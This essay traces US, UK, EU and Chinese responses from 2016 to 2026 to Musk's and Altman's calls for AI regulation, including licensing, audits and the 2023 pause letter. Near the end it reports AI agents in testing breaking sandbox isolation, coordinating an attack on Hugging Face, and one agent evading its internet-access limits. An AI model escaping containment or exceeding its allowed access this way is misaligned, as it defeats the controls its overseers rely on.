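On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it as the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In his opening remarks Cruz mentioned privacy and changes at work, but he focused on the risk of ceding American leadership to China and Russia.

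Musk did not testify, but the senators discussed his warning. At MIT in 2014 he had compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and Cruz asked whether the concern was justified, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). Route Fifty (2016) reported that Cruz also asked, referring to the *Terminator* films, whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online".

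The witnesses saw no imminent threat. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft blamed Hollywood for much of the hyperbole, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called existing systems "idiot savants". But they all agreed that people should start thinking about the dangers immediately. Musk also wanted early action, but he was calling for a regulator, while the witnesses meant research and ethics teaching.

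Greg Brockman of OpenAI, one of the witnesses, introduced the organisation in his written evidence, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, as a non-profit chaired by Altman and Musk. Both men had publicly asked for regulation, and this was the first time their organisation had the attention of Congress. Brockman asked for more money for basic research, more competitive pay for academics, public contests to measure progress, careful government monitoring and forecasting, and regular meetings between officials and companies. He did not ask for an agency, a licence or any binding rule. According to The Register (2016), he also told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to answer the questions people could answer now.

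Brockman's monitoring plan was sensible and closely followed what the White House had recommended seven weeks earlier. Companies would learn in the meetings what officials needed to know, then track those things in their own work and report them. The plan relied on laboratories publishing their results, since officials would otherwise learn only what companies chose to tell them. Brockman assured the senators that industry laboratories "are publishing everything they discover". This was already a slight exaggeration in 2016, and OpenAI itself withheld the full version of GPT-2 a little over two years later.

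The contests measured progress well, but they also sped it up, which Altman might have worried about in 2015. Brockman described a race for self-driving cars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best car completed seven miles of a 150-mile course, and three years later six of eleven teams finished a harder, urban one. He also credited an image-recognition contest with starting the current boom in AI.

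The senators were more interested in promoting AI's growth than in controlling it. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how the United States could win the "talent war", and the Computing Research Association noted that members seemed especially interested in removing barriers to innovation. Congress may not have listened to Musk in 2016 partly because the witness from the laboratory he co-chaired did not repeat his call for regulation.

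On 12 December 2017 Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, with a matching bill in the House. The act would have required the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a committee of experts from industry, universities, labour unions and civil society to advise on jobs, competitiveness, bias and privacy, and to report within about a year and a half. The bill defined general AI in nearly the same words as the White House had in 2016. Its committee resembled the one Musk suggested in November 2018. The proposed committee would have had no power to make companies answer questions, and Congress never voted on the bill.

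Congress had meanwhile created another advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, through the annual defence act that Trump signed in August 2018. The commission had 15 members. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said at a Paris conference in May 2018 that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. The other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and three of the five witnesses at Cruz's hearing, Horvitz, Moore and Steve Chien of NASA. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission asked for tens of billions of dollars for AI research and chip-making so that the United States would stay ahead of China. It also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, a measure Musk had supported in 2015.

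The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had time, staff and access to classified information, and it studied AI for more than two years, as Musk had wanted a committee to do. It then recommended developing AI faster. Musk had assumed that officials who learned about AI would become afraid and regulate it, but the commission's members became alarmed about China instead. The chair and several members came from companies that sold AI, which must have made this more likely.

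The House came closer to Altman's subject on 26 June 2018, when two subcommittees held a hearing on the difference between narrow and general AI. According to the House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), staff also wanted to cover research into general AI and its "game-changing potential". The government's auditors sent their chief scientist, Tim Persons. In his *Opening Statement*, Lipinski (2018) believed that AI was the stuff of dreams but strongly feared that it could also be the stuff of nightmares. In hers, Johnson (2018) wanted the committee to support policies that ensured safe and responsible development.

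Brockman testified again four months after Musk had left OpenAI's board. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he defined general AI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and said OpenAI divided its work among capabilities, safety and policy. This gave members of Congress an unusually direct statement from a company of what it was trying to build. No rule on such systems followed. When the same committee heard from OpenAI's Jack Clark a year later, the subjects were bias, jobs and health care, according to COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*.

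Johnson introduced the National AI Initiative Act in the House in 2020, and Congress passed it as part of a defence bill on 1 January 2021. The Act funded research, created a small White House office to coordinate it, and revived the idea of an advisory committee, which first met in May 2022. Congress also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the institute published in January 2023.

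### The governors

Governor Hickenlooper of Colorado was the official most visibly moved by Musk's speech in Providence. He told NPR that "you could have heard a pin drop" and that he had thought about the speech more than anything else he heard that weekend. He worried that somebody could use powerful AI to turn off a city's electricity or water. KPBS reported that he was looking into how states could respond. He suggested that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together, as some were doing on health care.

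The method produced a joint plan to stabilise health insurance markets, which Hickenlooper, Governor John Kasich of Ohio and six others sent to Congress at the end of August 2017. The governors do not seem to have produced a joint plan on AI, and Hickenlooper left office in January 2019. Brian Sandoval of Nevada, who had interviewed Musk on stage, took over the governors' association the same weekend. He spent his year as chairman on new technology, but his programme aimed to help states adopt innovations in energy and transport, such as self-driving cars.

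Hickenlooper's comparison suggests why. Governors run much of the health system and could ask Washington for specific changes to it, but most states had no advanced AI laboratory, and Musk had not proposed a rule for them to pass. Hickenlooper returned to the subject as a US senator, and in 2024 he proposed national guidelines for outside auditors of AI companies.

California was the state best placed to act, because OpenAI and Google were there. On 30 August 2018, about a week before Musk complained to Rogan, its legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute had drawn up the principles at a conference in January 2017, and Musk had signed them. One of the 23 principles is that AI systems designed to improve themselves must be subject to strict safety and control measures. This is the clearest case in these years of legislators adopting a text Musk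 had signed. But the endorsement was a resolution, so it placed no obligations on companies, and nobody defined which measures would count as strict.

The states' binding laws covered particular uses of AI. Besides Washington's facial recognition law, an Illinois law in force from 2020 required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 Colorado barred insurers from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly. These laws addressed the concerns of Musk's critics more than his own.

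### Britain

The British House of Commons' science committee published its report on robotics and AI on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own. The committee thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field" but wanted scrutiny to start immediately. It proposed a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to examine the social, ethical and legal questions and advise on principles for governing the technology.

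The UK government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017. The centre could advise ministers and publish reviews but could not order a company to hand over information. Ministers said they would give it a basis in law but had not done so by the end of 2022.

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee similarly concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in their own industries. It offered five principles for a voluntary code, one of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. That principle is stricter than anything Musk asked for, since it would forbid many weapons outright, but the code would not be binding.

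Britain was unusual in acknowledging the long-term danger in an official strategy. In September 2021 ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals do not match people's, a concern close to Altman's premise of 2015. They promised to work with researchers and the defence and security services on preventing catastrophes. But the government's July 2022 plans for regulation left AI to existing regulators and asked them to concentrate on real, identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones. Because nobody had yet built such machines, this excluded the risk that ministers had acknowledged in 2021.

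### The European Union

The European Parliament came closer than any other legislature to asking for an AI agency. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI that would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. It also called for a register of advanced robots and included model licences under which designers would build in "kill switches".

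Some of this looks like Altman's 2015 post. The Parliament cited Asimov's laws of robotics, though it treated them as addressed to the people who design and operate robots, since nobody can turn the laws into computer code. But the agency was to advise governments, as Calo's robotics commission would have, and the resolution did not ask that it inspect laboratories or halt their work. The register would have covered robots on the market, not software in development, and the licences were models that designers could adopt.

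No document seems to link the resolution to Musk or Altman. The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up its working group on robotics in January 2015, three months after Musk's remark at MIT and before Altman wrote anything on the subject. Members did share some of their fears at first. A May 2016 draft by Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the work, warned that AI could overtake human intelligence within a few decades and threaten humanity's ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The final text kept only the possibility that AI could surpass people in the long term.

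The press focused mostly on another idea, that the most sophisticated robots might one day be given legal status as "electronic persons" so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, arguing that this would let manufacturers escape liability. The dispute probably weakened support for the agency. The Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons, and it did not create the agency.

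The European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and proposed a law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021. Under the proposal, governments could not use AI to give people a general social score, and police could use live facial recognition in public only in limited cases. Companies selling AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending or border control, would have to manage its risks, check the data they trained it on, keep records, make sure a person could oversee and stop it, and check that it met these requirements before selling it. The Commission expected about 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. Companies would also have to make sure people knew when they were talking to a chatbot.

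The largest fines were €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever was higher. A company with sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €6 billion. Fines of this size were large enough to matter even to Google, though a fine deters only if officials are likely to impose it.

The EU's proposed AI Act was proactive regulation in the ordinary sense, because an employer would have to check a hiring program before using it, rather than wait for lawsuits. It was not the kind Musk or Altman wanted, because its duties depended on a system's use, and a company training a powerful general model had not yet chosen one. In December 2022 the EU's member governments agreed to add rules for general-purpose systems, but also to exempt research and development, where Altman thought the danger would begin.

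Pichai and IBM called for rules proportionate to risk in January 2020, and the European Commission's proposal took that approach. This is weak evidence that they influenced it, since Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she took over the Commission in 2019, and risk is an obvious way to organise such a law. The better-documented lobbying came later, when OpenAI and others argued about general-purpose systems.

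### What was in force by the end of 2022

China had the strongest binding measure for giving government insight into AI. From March 2022, companies in China whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration. That August, the regulator published a first list of 30, including products of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Chinese officials could demand information about an algorithm, which no American official could do for AI in general. But the register's main purpose was to control what people see online, and it covered algorithms already in use, so officials could not have used it to learn what a laboratory was about to build.

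On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, which did more to slow developers of advanced AI than any other government measure in this period. The rules set thresholds of computing power, much as a regulator could have done using Altman's figures for the brain. But their purpose was to hold back China's military, and American laboratories could buy as many chips as before. The same week, the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, five non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy.

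Musk's complaint that governments did not listen is accurate if listening means doing what he asked, since no government had given anyone power over the development of advanced AI. But it is unfair to the officials who asked witnesses about his warning, accepted part of the case for monitoring and, in California, endorsed principles he had signed. They declined the rest mainly because experts, including the one from OpenAI, told them there was time.

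| Request | Closest measure by the end of 2022 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Government insight into what developers are doing | White House recommendation to monitor AI (2016); US order to report crashes of automated cars (2021); China's register of recommendation algorithms (2022) | Any duty to tell officials about an advanced system before its release |
| A new agency | Advisory bodies in the United States and Britain; the European Parliament's request for an EU agency (2017) | Any body with power over AI developers in general |
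| Safeguards during development | California's endorsement of the Asilomar principles (2018); voluntary EU ethics guidelines (2019) | Any binding rule on isolated computers, human approval of self-improvement or outside code review |
| Power to halt development | US limits on exports of AI chips to China (2022) | Any power to stop a company's work because it was unsafe |
| Rules on particular uses | State laws on facial recognition, job interviews, insurance and bots; China's rules on recommendation algorithms | A dedicated treaty on autonomous weapons; a US federal law on facial recognition; the EU's AI Act, still a proposal |

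## Altman in 2023 and after, compared with 2015

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a regulator, eight years after he had asked for one on his blog. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Microsoft had since promised the company billions of dollars. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing with a recording of a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who had long criticised the AI industry's claims.

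### A licence that officials could take away

Altman gave his clearest answer when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence if necessary (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He would set safety standards as tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape to other computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of the company and the agency.

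The licence addressed the largest gap in the 2015 plan, which never said what would happen to a company that refused to comply. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared it to the licence required to build a nuclear power plant. Altman agreed that an agency should "clearly" be able to revoke a company's licence.

The tests and audits also improved on Altman's 2015 proposal that companies periodically show officials their systems, which would have let each company decide what to show. Outside testers choose what to test, although they can still miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for.

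Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that went into a model, and that officials would have to adjust it as methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs or help create new biological agents, though he admitted it would be harder to write.

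The biological example is a good threshold because very few people have that ability and its misuse could kill millions. Persuasion is a much worse one. Altman had already told Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's top Republican, that manipulation by AI models was one of his greatest concerns, and the 2024 election was a year away. If he was right to worry about existing models, a persuasion threshold applied literally might have required a license for GPT-4, which he did not intend.

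Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time to arrive. Hirono replied that by then people would be talking about major harms. Her objection is a strong one, since an agency needs staff, tests and legal powers before the first dangerous model appears, and federal rules alone often take years. Altman's answer also meant that the licence would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling.

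The hearing came close to the argument of Altman's 2015 posts only once. Blumenthal read him the opening sentence of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested he might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman answered that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", a much milder warning than the sentence Blumenthal had read. Two weeks later, however, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

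### An international inspectorate

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its longer-term plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. In 2015, Altman had put SMI "decades away". The three also argued for proactive regulation in a single line, writing that because of the possible threat to human existence "we can't just be reactive".

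The three men expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The AI equivalent would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed them, and set security requirements. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

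This body would be stronger than the IAEA, which leaves national governments to license reactors and decide who may run them. The IAEA's inspectors measure and track nuclear material, and if a country cheats, the agency can only report it to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The OpenAI post proposes more power over AI companies than countries have ever given an international body over nuclear power, but does not explain why they would agree.

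When Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois asked how an American agency could have any effect abroad, Altman argued that training large models takes specialised chips, that few companies can supply them, and that the United States has power over those companies, so it could set standards that others would have to meet. He admitted that the idea sounded naive. It has some force because chips are physical goods made in a few factories. It is weakest against China, the country that American officials worry about most, since a government cut off from chips has strong reason to make its own and little reason to let inspectors in.

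The post's most restrictive idea was that the leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grows at the frontier each year. It does not suggest a unit of measurement, and the choice matters a lot. Suppose the rule lets the largest training run use three times as much computing power each year, while better methods halve the computing power needed for any given result. Effective growth is then

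3 × 2 = 6 times a year,

and after three years the best model has had the equivalent of 6^3 = 216 times as much computing power, against the 3^3 = 27 that the rule seems to allow. Officials could limit measured ability instead, but the industry has no agreed scale for it.

A limit on frontier models would also have hurt OpenAI more than anyone else in May 2023, because GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market and competitors below the limit could have kept catching up. This is evidence that the proposal was sincere, though Altman risked little by making it, since no government was about to impose such a limit.

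### The two positions clause by clause

The 2015 post, the Senate testimony and the OpenAI post compare as follows:

| | Altman's post, March 2015 | Senate testimony, 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's post, 22 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Groups developing SMI, which the post does not define | Any project above a threshold, but not the models then on sale | Superintelligence projects above a threshold |
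| What triggers oversight | Signs that a group is training or using significant machine intelligence; an unspecified "checkpoint" for safeguards | Dangerous abilities, or computing power as an easier substitute | Capability, or resources such as computing power |
| What the regulator sees | Periodic demonstrations of what systems can do, but not how they work | Results of required tests and independent audits | The systems themselves, through inspections and audits; perhaps computing and energy use |
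| What it can forbid | Work on networked computers, self-improvement without human approval, and nearly any action by the first SMI | Developing or releasing a covered model without a licence, or releasing one that fails the tests | Deployment that is too wide or insecure; perhaps growth above a yearly limit |
| Who enforces it | A new US agency, with similar rules in other countries | A new US agency, with standards that have global effect | An international authority |
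| Small firms and open models | Not mentioned, except that rules should slow innovation as little as possible | Lighter rules, so that start-ups, researchers and open-source projects can continue | No licences or audits below the threshold |

In 2023, as in 2015, Altman believed that ordinary technology rules were not enough for the most powerful systems, asked for a new agency, and wanted to exempt everyone else. His proposals also still let companies keep their methods to themselves, as he had supported in 2015. At the hearing, Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had learned from. He and Montgomery both wanted companies to disclose such information, but Altman's three rules did not require it.

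The licence, the audits, the international authority and the exemption for small developers were all new. The exemption is a better answer than it may seem to the charge that licensing protects large companies. If a licence cost $20 million, a laboratory spending $1 million on a model could not afford it, but the licence would add only a tenth to the costs of one spending $200 million. If the licence were required only above about $200 million in spending, it would keep out few companies that could otherwise afford to compete. If officials lowered that threshold over time, as they might have to when training becomes cheaper, small companies would lose this protection.

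Altman dropped the operating rules he had proposed for the first SMI, but this was a small loss because nobody had known how to implement them. Dropping the development safeguards mattered more. The three rules he gave Kennedy did not require isolated computers or a person's approval for each round of self-improvement. Most of the tests he proposed in 2023 applied at release, but the accident he had feared in 2015 could happen while a company was still building the system.

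### Why he changed his position

In 2015 Altman ran a firm that invested in start-ups, and his proposals would have cost it little. In 2023 he ran OpenAI, the company that his proposed agency would regulate first. His 2015 proposal to develop AI on isolated computers would have been incompatible with OpenAI's business, which in spring 2023 had begun connecting ChatGPT to the internet through add-on programs. He had also proposed that the first superhuman machine intelligence do nothing except watch for others, which would have given Microsoft a very poor return on its investment.

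Self-interest explains which rules disappeared, but Altman also had a theory of safety that he had lacked, or at least had not written about, in 2015. He told Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. OpenAI released its systems while they were still weak so that the public, companies and legislators could find the problems and write the rules they needed. This approach is nearly the opposite of keeping a system on isolated computers.

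Releasing weak systems early works well against harms that weak systems already cause, such as fake citations or bad medical advice, but poorly against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful.

Altman had also changed his mind about safety research. His 2015 post said that the work needed for safeguards was "almost entirely separate" from the work then making AI better. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, he spoke to protesters outside a lecture hall in London. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes one of them, Gideon Futerman, as saying that Altman thought safety and capabilities could not be separated. The new view is plausible, because researchers learn how to control language models partly by working on good ones, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to build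 better ones.

His view of the likely outcome had also changed. In 2015 he thought SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems but wrote that this was "not the default case". The 2023 post gave two reasons for building superintelligence. It was expected to lead to "a much better world", and stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, which might still fail. Altman had privately made roughly the second point in May 2015, when he told Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI.

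A more favourable explanation for the licences is that Altman's new proposal was more precise partly because the industry had become easier to describe. In 2015, regulation would have had to cover an unknown number of groups using unknown methods. By 2023, a few companies were training large models in a similar way, and a regulator could count their chips.

### How senators received him

Durbin called the hearing historic. He said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Several senators supported a new federal agency. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they included Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch of Vermont and Cory Booker of New Jersey. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it, and Altman said he loved his current job. He also told Kennedy that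 he had no equity in OpenAI, though he later acknowledged a small indirect stake through an investment fund.

The two senators in charge raised the most useful doubts. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around 'em" if they lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley thought agencies usually ended up controlled by the industries they were supposed to watch, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Altman seemed to think they already could, and said clearer laws would be good. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more.

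Marcus also warned that Congress might appear to act while producing rules that only kept out small competitors, but he told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Montgomery was the only witness who opposed a new agency, because IBM wanted existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI. After Booker questioned her, she accepted that one might be needed eventually.

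Altman did not support the March 2023 open letter's call for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Hawley asked about it, Altman said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but that what mattered was the standards a model had to meet, "not a calendar clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop. His emphasis on standards is sensible, since a company that waits six months without a test to pass has no way to know when it is safe to continue. His position also left the decision to stop with OpenAI until an agency existed.

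There was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). That September, Blumenthal and Hawley produced an outline for a law, but it was never enacted. It included an independent body to license AI companies, as Altman had wanted, but it gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose maker should register, while Altman would have left GPT-4 out.

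### The threat to leave Europe

On 24 May, while in London on a tour to meet leaders and regulators, Altman told reporters that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if it was unable to comply with the AI Act. Perrigo reported that Altman objected mainly to the possibility that the law would label models such as GPT-4 "high risk", which OpenAI had been arguing against since its 2022 paper to EU officials. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and promised to try to comply, but said there were technical limits to what was possible.

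Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman the next day of attempting "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Altman backed down on 26 May, writing that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* also quotes him saying that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard officials were going to pull it back.

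Altman's position was consistent in a narrow sense. He wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the models he was selling, and the European draft would have put heavier duties on the models he was selling. But the EU was preparing a broad and binding AI law when Congress was not close to passing one, and he responded by complaining about its contents and mentioning leaving. Blumenthal had described this pattern a week earlier, when he said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", though he had thought the AI companies were different.

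OpenAI stayed in Europe, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. It accepted more duties there than it had in the United States.

### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman had told the senators that OpenAI was unusual in being governed by a non-profit. That November the non-profit's board dismissed him, but it took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, a reversal that would have been harder to force on an outside regulator.

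The US government never created the agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. This was fairly close to the observation Altman had wanted in 2015, and it let officials see a model but not stop it. In August 2024 OpenAI also voluntarily agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test its models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

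The same month, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that was milder than what Altman had proposed to Kennedy. It would have applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, but they would not have needed a licence. OpenAI argued that rules for such models should come from the federal government, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

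The argument for federal rules is reasonable, since national security is a federal matter and fifty different laws would be a nuisance. But Congress had passed nothing in the 15 months since Altman's testimony, so in practice the choice was between a state law and no law. In 2015 he had dismissed the worry that "a little bit of regulation" would make the United States lose its lead, but his company now cited the same worry as a reason to reject a bill.

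In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. They included a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with relief from state laws in return, but no licence requirement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also wanted changes to Biden's limits on chip exports and permission to train models on copyrighted material, arguing that China was "unlikely to respect" American or European intellectual property rules.

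Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. He praised the American "spirit of innovation", and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from 2023. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and created a heavy-handed system of prior government approval for AI, Altman said that would be "disastrous".

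Cruz's question was loaded, and his description of Europe was not very accurate, because the AI Act does not require companies to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Somebody could consistently oppose prior approval for ordinary AI and support it above a high threshold, as Altman had in 2023. But the licensing he described to Kennedy was a form of prior approval, since a company could not have released a model until it passed the agency's tests. Two years later, when AI was much more capable, Altman warned against prior approval in general.

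Republicans now controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January that came close to OpenAI's best. The race to build AI, which Altman and Musk had once given as a reason for a regulator to slow every developer, had become an argument against slowing any of them. In August Brockman, who had helped write the 2023 post on superintelligence, was among the backers of a new political fund that opposed strict state laws on AI.

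### The return to mandatory rules in 2026

Altman had begun to change direction again by February 2026. At a summit in New Delhi, he said the world urgently needed safeguards for AI, as it has for other powerful technologies, and might need something like the IAEA, AFP reported.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Software barriers had failed to contain the agents, a job for which Altman had once wanted physically isolated computers. The attack was much closer to the accident he described in his 2015 post than to anything the senators discussed in 2023, because it happened during testing rather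 than after release. For the same reason, a licence that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. The important change from the voluntary partnership of March 2025 was that the rules would be mandatory. Hawley opened an investigation of the company over the break-in that same week, Axios reported. In 2023 he had asked Altman why people should not be able to sue Altman.

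Three days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Altman had thanked "especially" for reading his 2015 drafts, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

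Evaluators working inside a company would see far more than officials could have seen at the periodic demonstrations in Altman's original plan. But the company invites them in and could ask them to leave. Coordinating the pace is close to the yearly limit that OpenAI suggested in 2023, and is harder for companies to do alone. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and any one of them gains by cheating. A government would have to permit the agreement and probably enforce it.

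On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. No official had ordered the pause, which was the kind Altman had told Hawley to expect. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

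On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The outside auditor resembles the third of Altman's rules from 2023, but the accord omits the licence and the mandatory safety tests for models. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the company's board, but there is no licence to withdraw. The accord also has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

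On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". In 2015 Altman wanted a new agency because he thought the technology industry no longer trusted the government, probably due to its intelligence services.

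## Musk in 2023 and after, compared with 2017

Musk called for a halt to training the most advanced AI systems about eight weeks before Altman asked senators to introduce licensing. He was among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which was dated 22 March and which Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange one quickly.

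Developers and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, official tracking of the most capable systems and of large amounts of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm.

Musk signed this letter but did not write it. The Future of Life Institute's staff warned in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that their answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Reuters reported that week that Musk's foundation was the institute's main funder, so he was closer to it than most signatories. But his own remarks are better evidence of what he wanted, and they differ from the letter in important ways.

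### A threshold and a date

In 2017 Musk never said which systems a regulator should pause or for how long. The letter specified both, though its threshold was vaguer than it looked. It covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, which the institute's staff explained as "larger", but a small model trained with better methods can outperform a bigger one. OpenAI had also refused to publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a competitor could not check whether its own system exceeded the threshold. This mattered less in practice because, as the staff pointed out, very few developers could train such a system.

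An early version of the letter stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, but Altman said it was not. The people asking for the halt had been wrong about what the leading company was doing, which is a fairly good argument for giving governments the insight into AI development that Musk had always wanted them to have.

A six-month halt could have delayed a new model by less than six months. Suppose that in March a company has enough chips to train a model in six months. Without a halt, it finishes in September. If it waits until September and doubles its chips in the meantime, training takes three months and it finishes in December, three months later than without the halt. The halt would have been useful mainly if people wrote the safety rules during it.

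Nobody found out whether they could have, because no leading laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium.

### Musk's own statements in 2023

In a Fox News interview broadcast on 17 April, Musk told Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation. He repeated his complaint that governments regulate only after something terrible has happened, and said that by then an AI might be in control. He wanted a government body that would learn about AI, consult the industry, and then propose rules.

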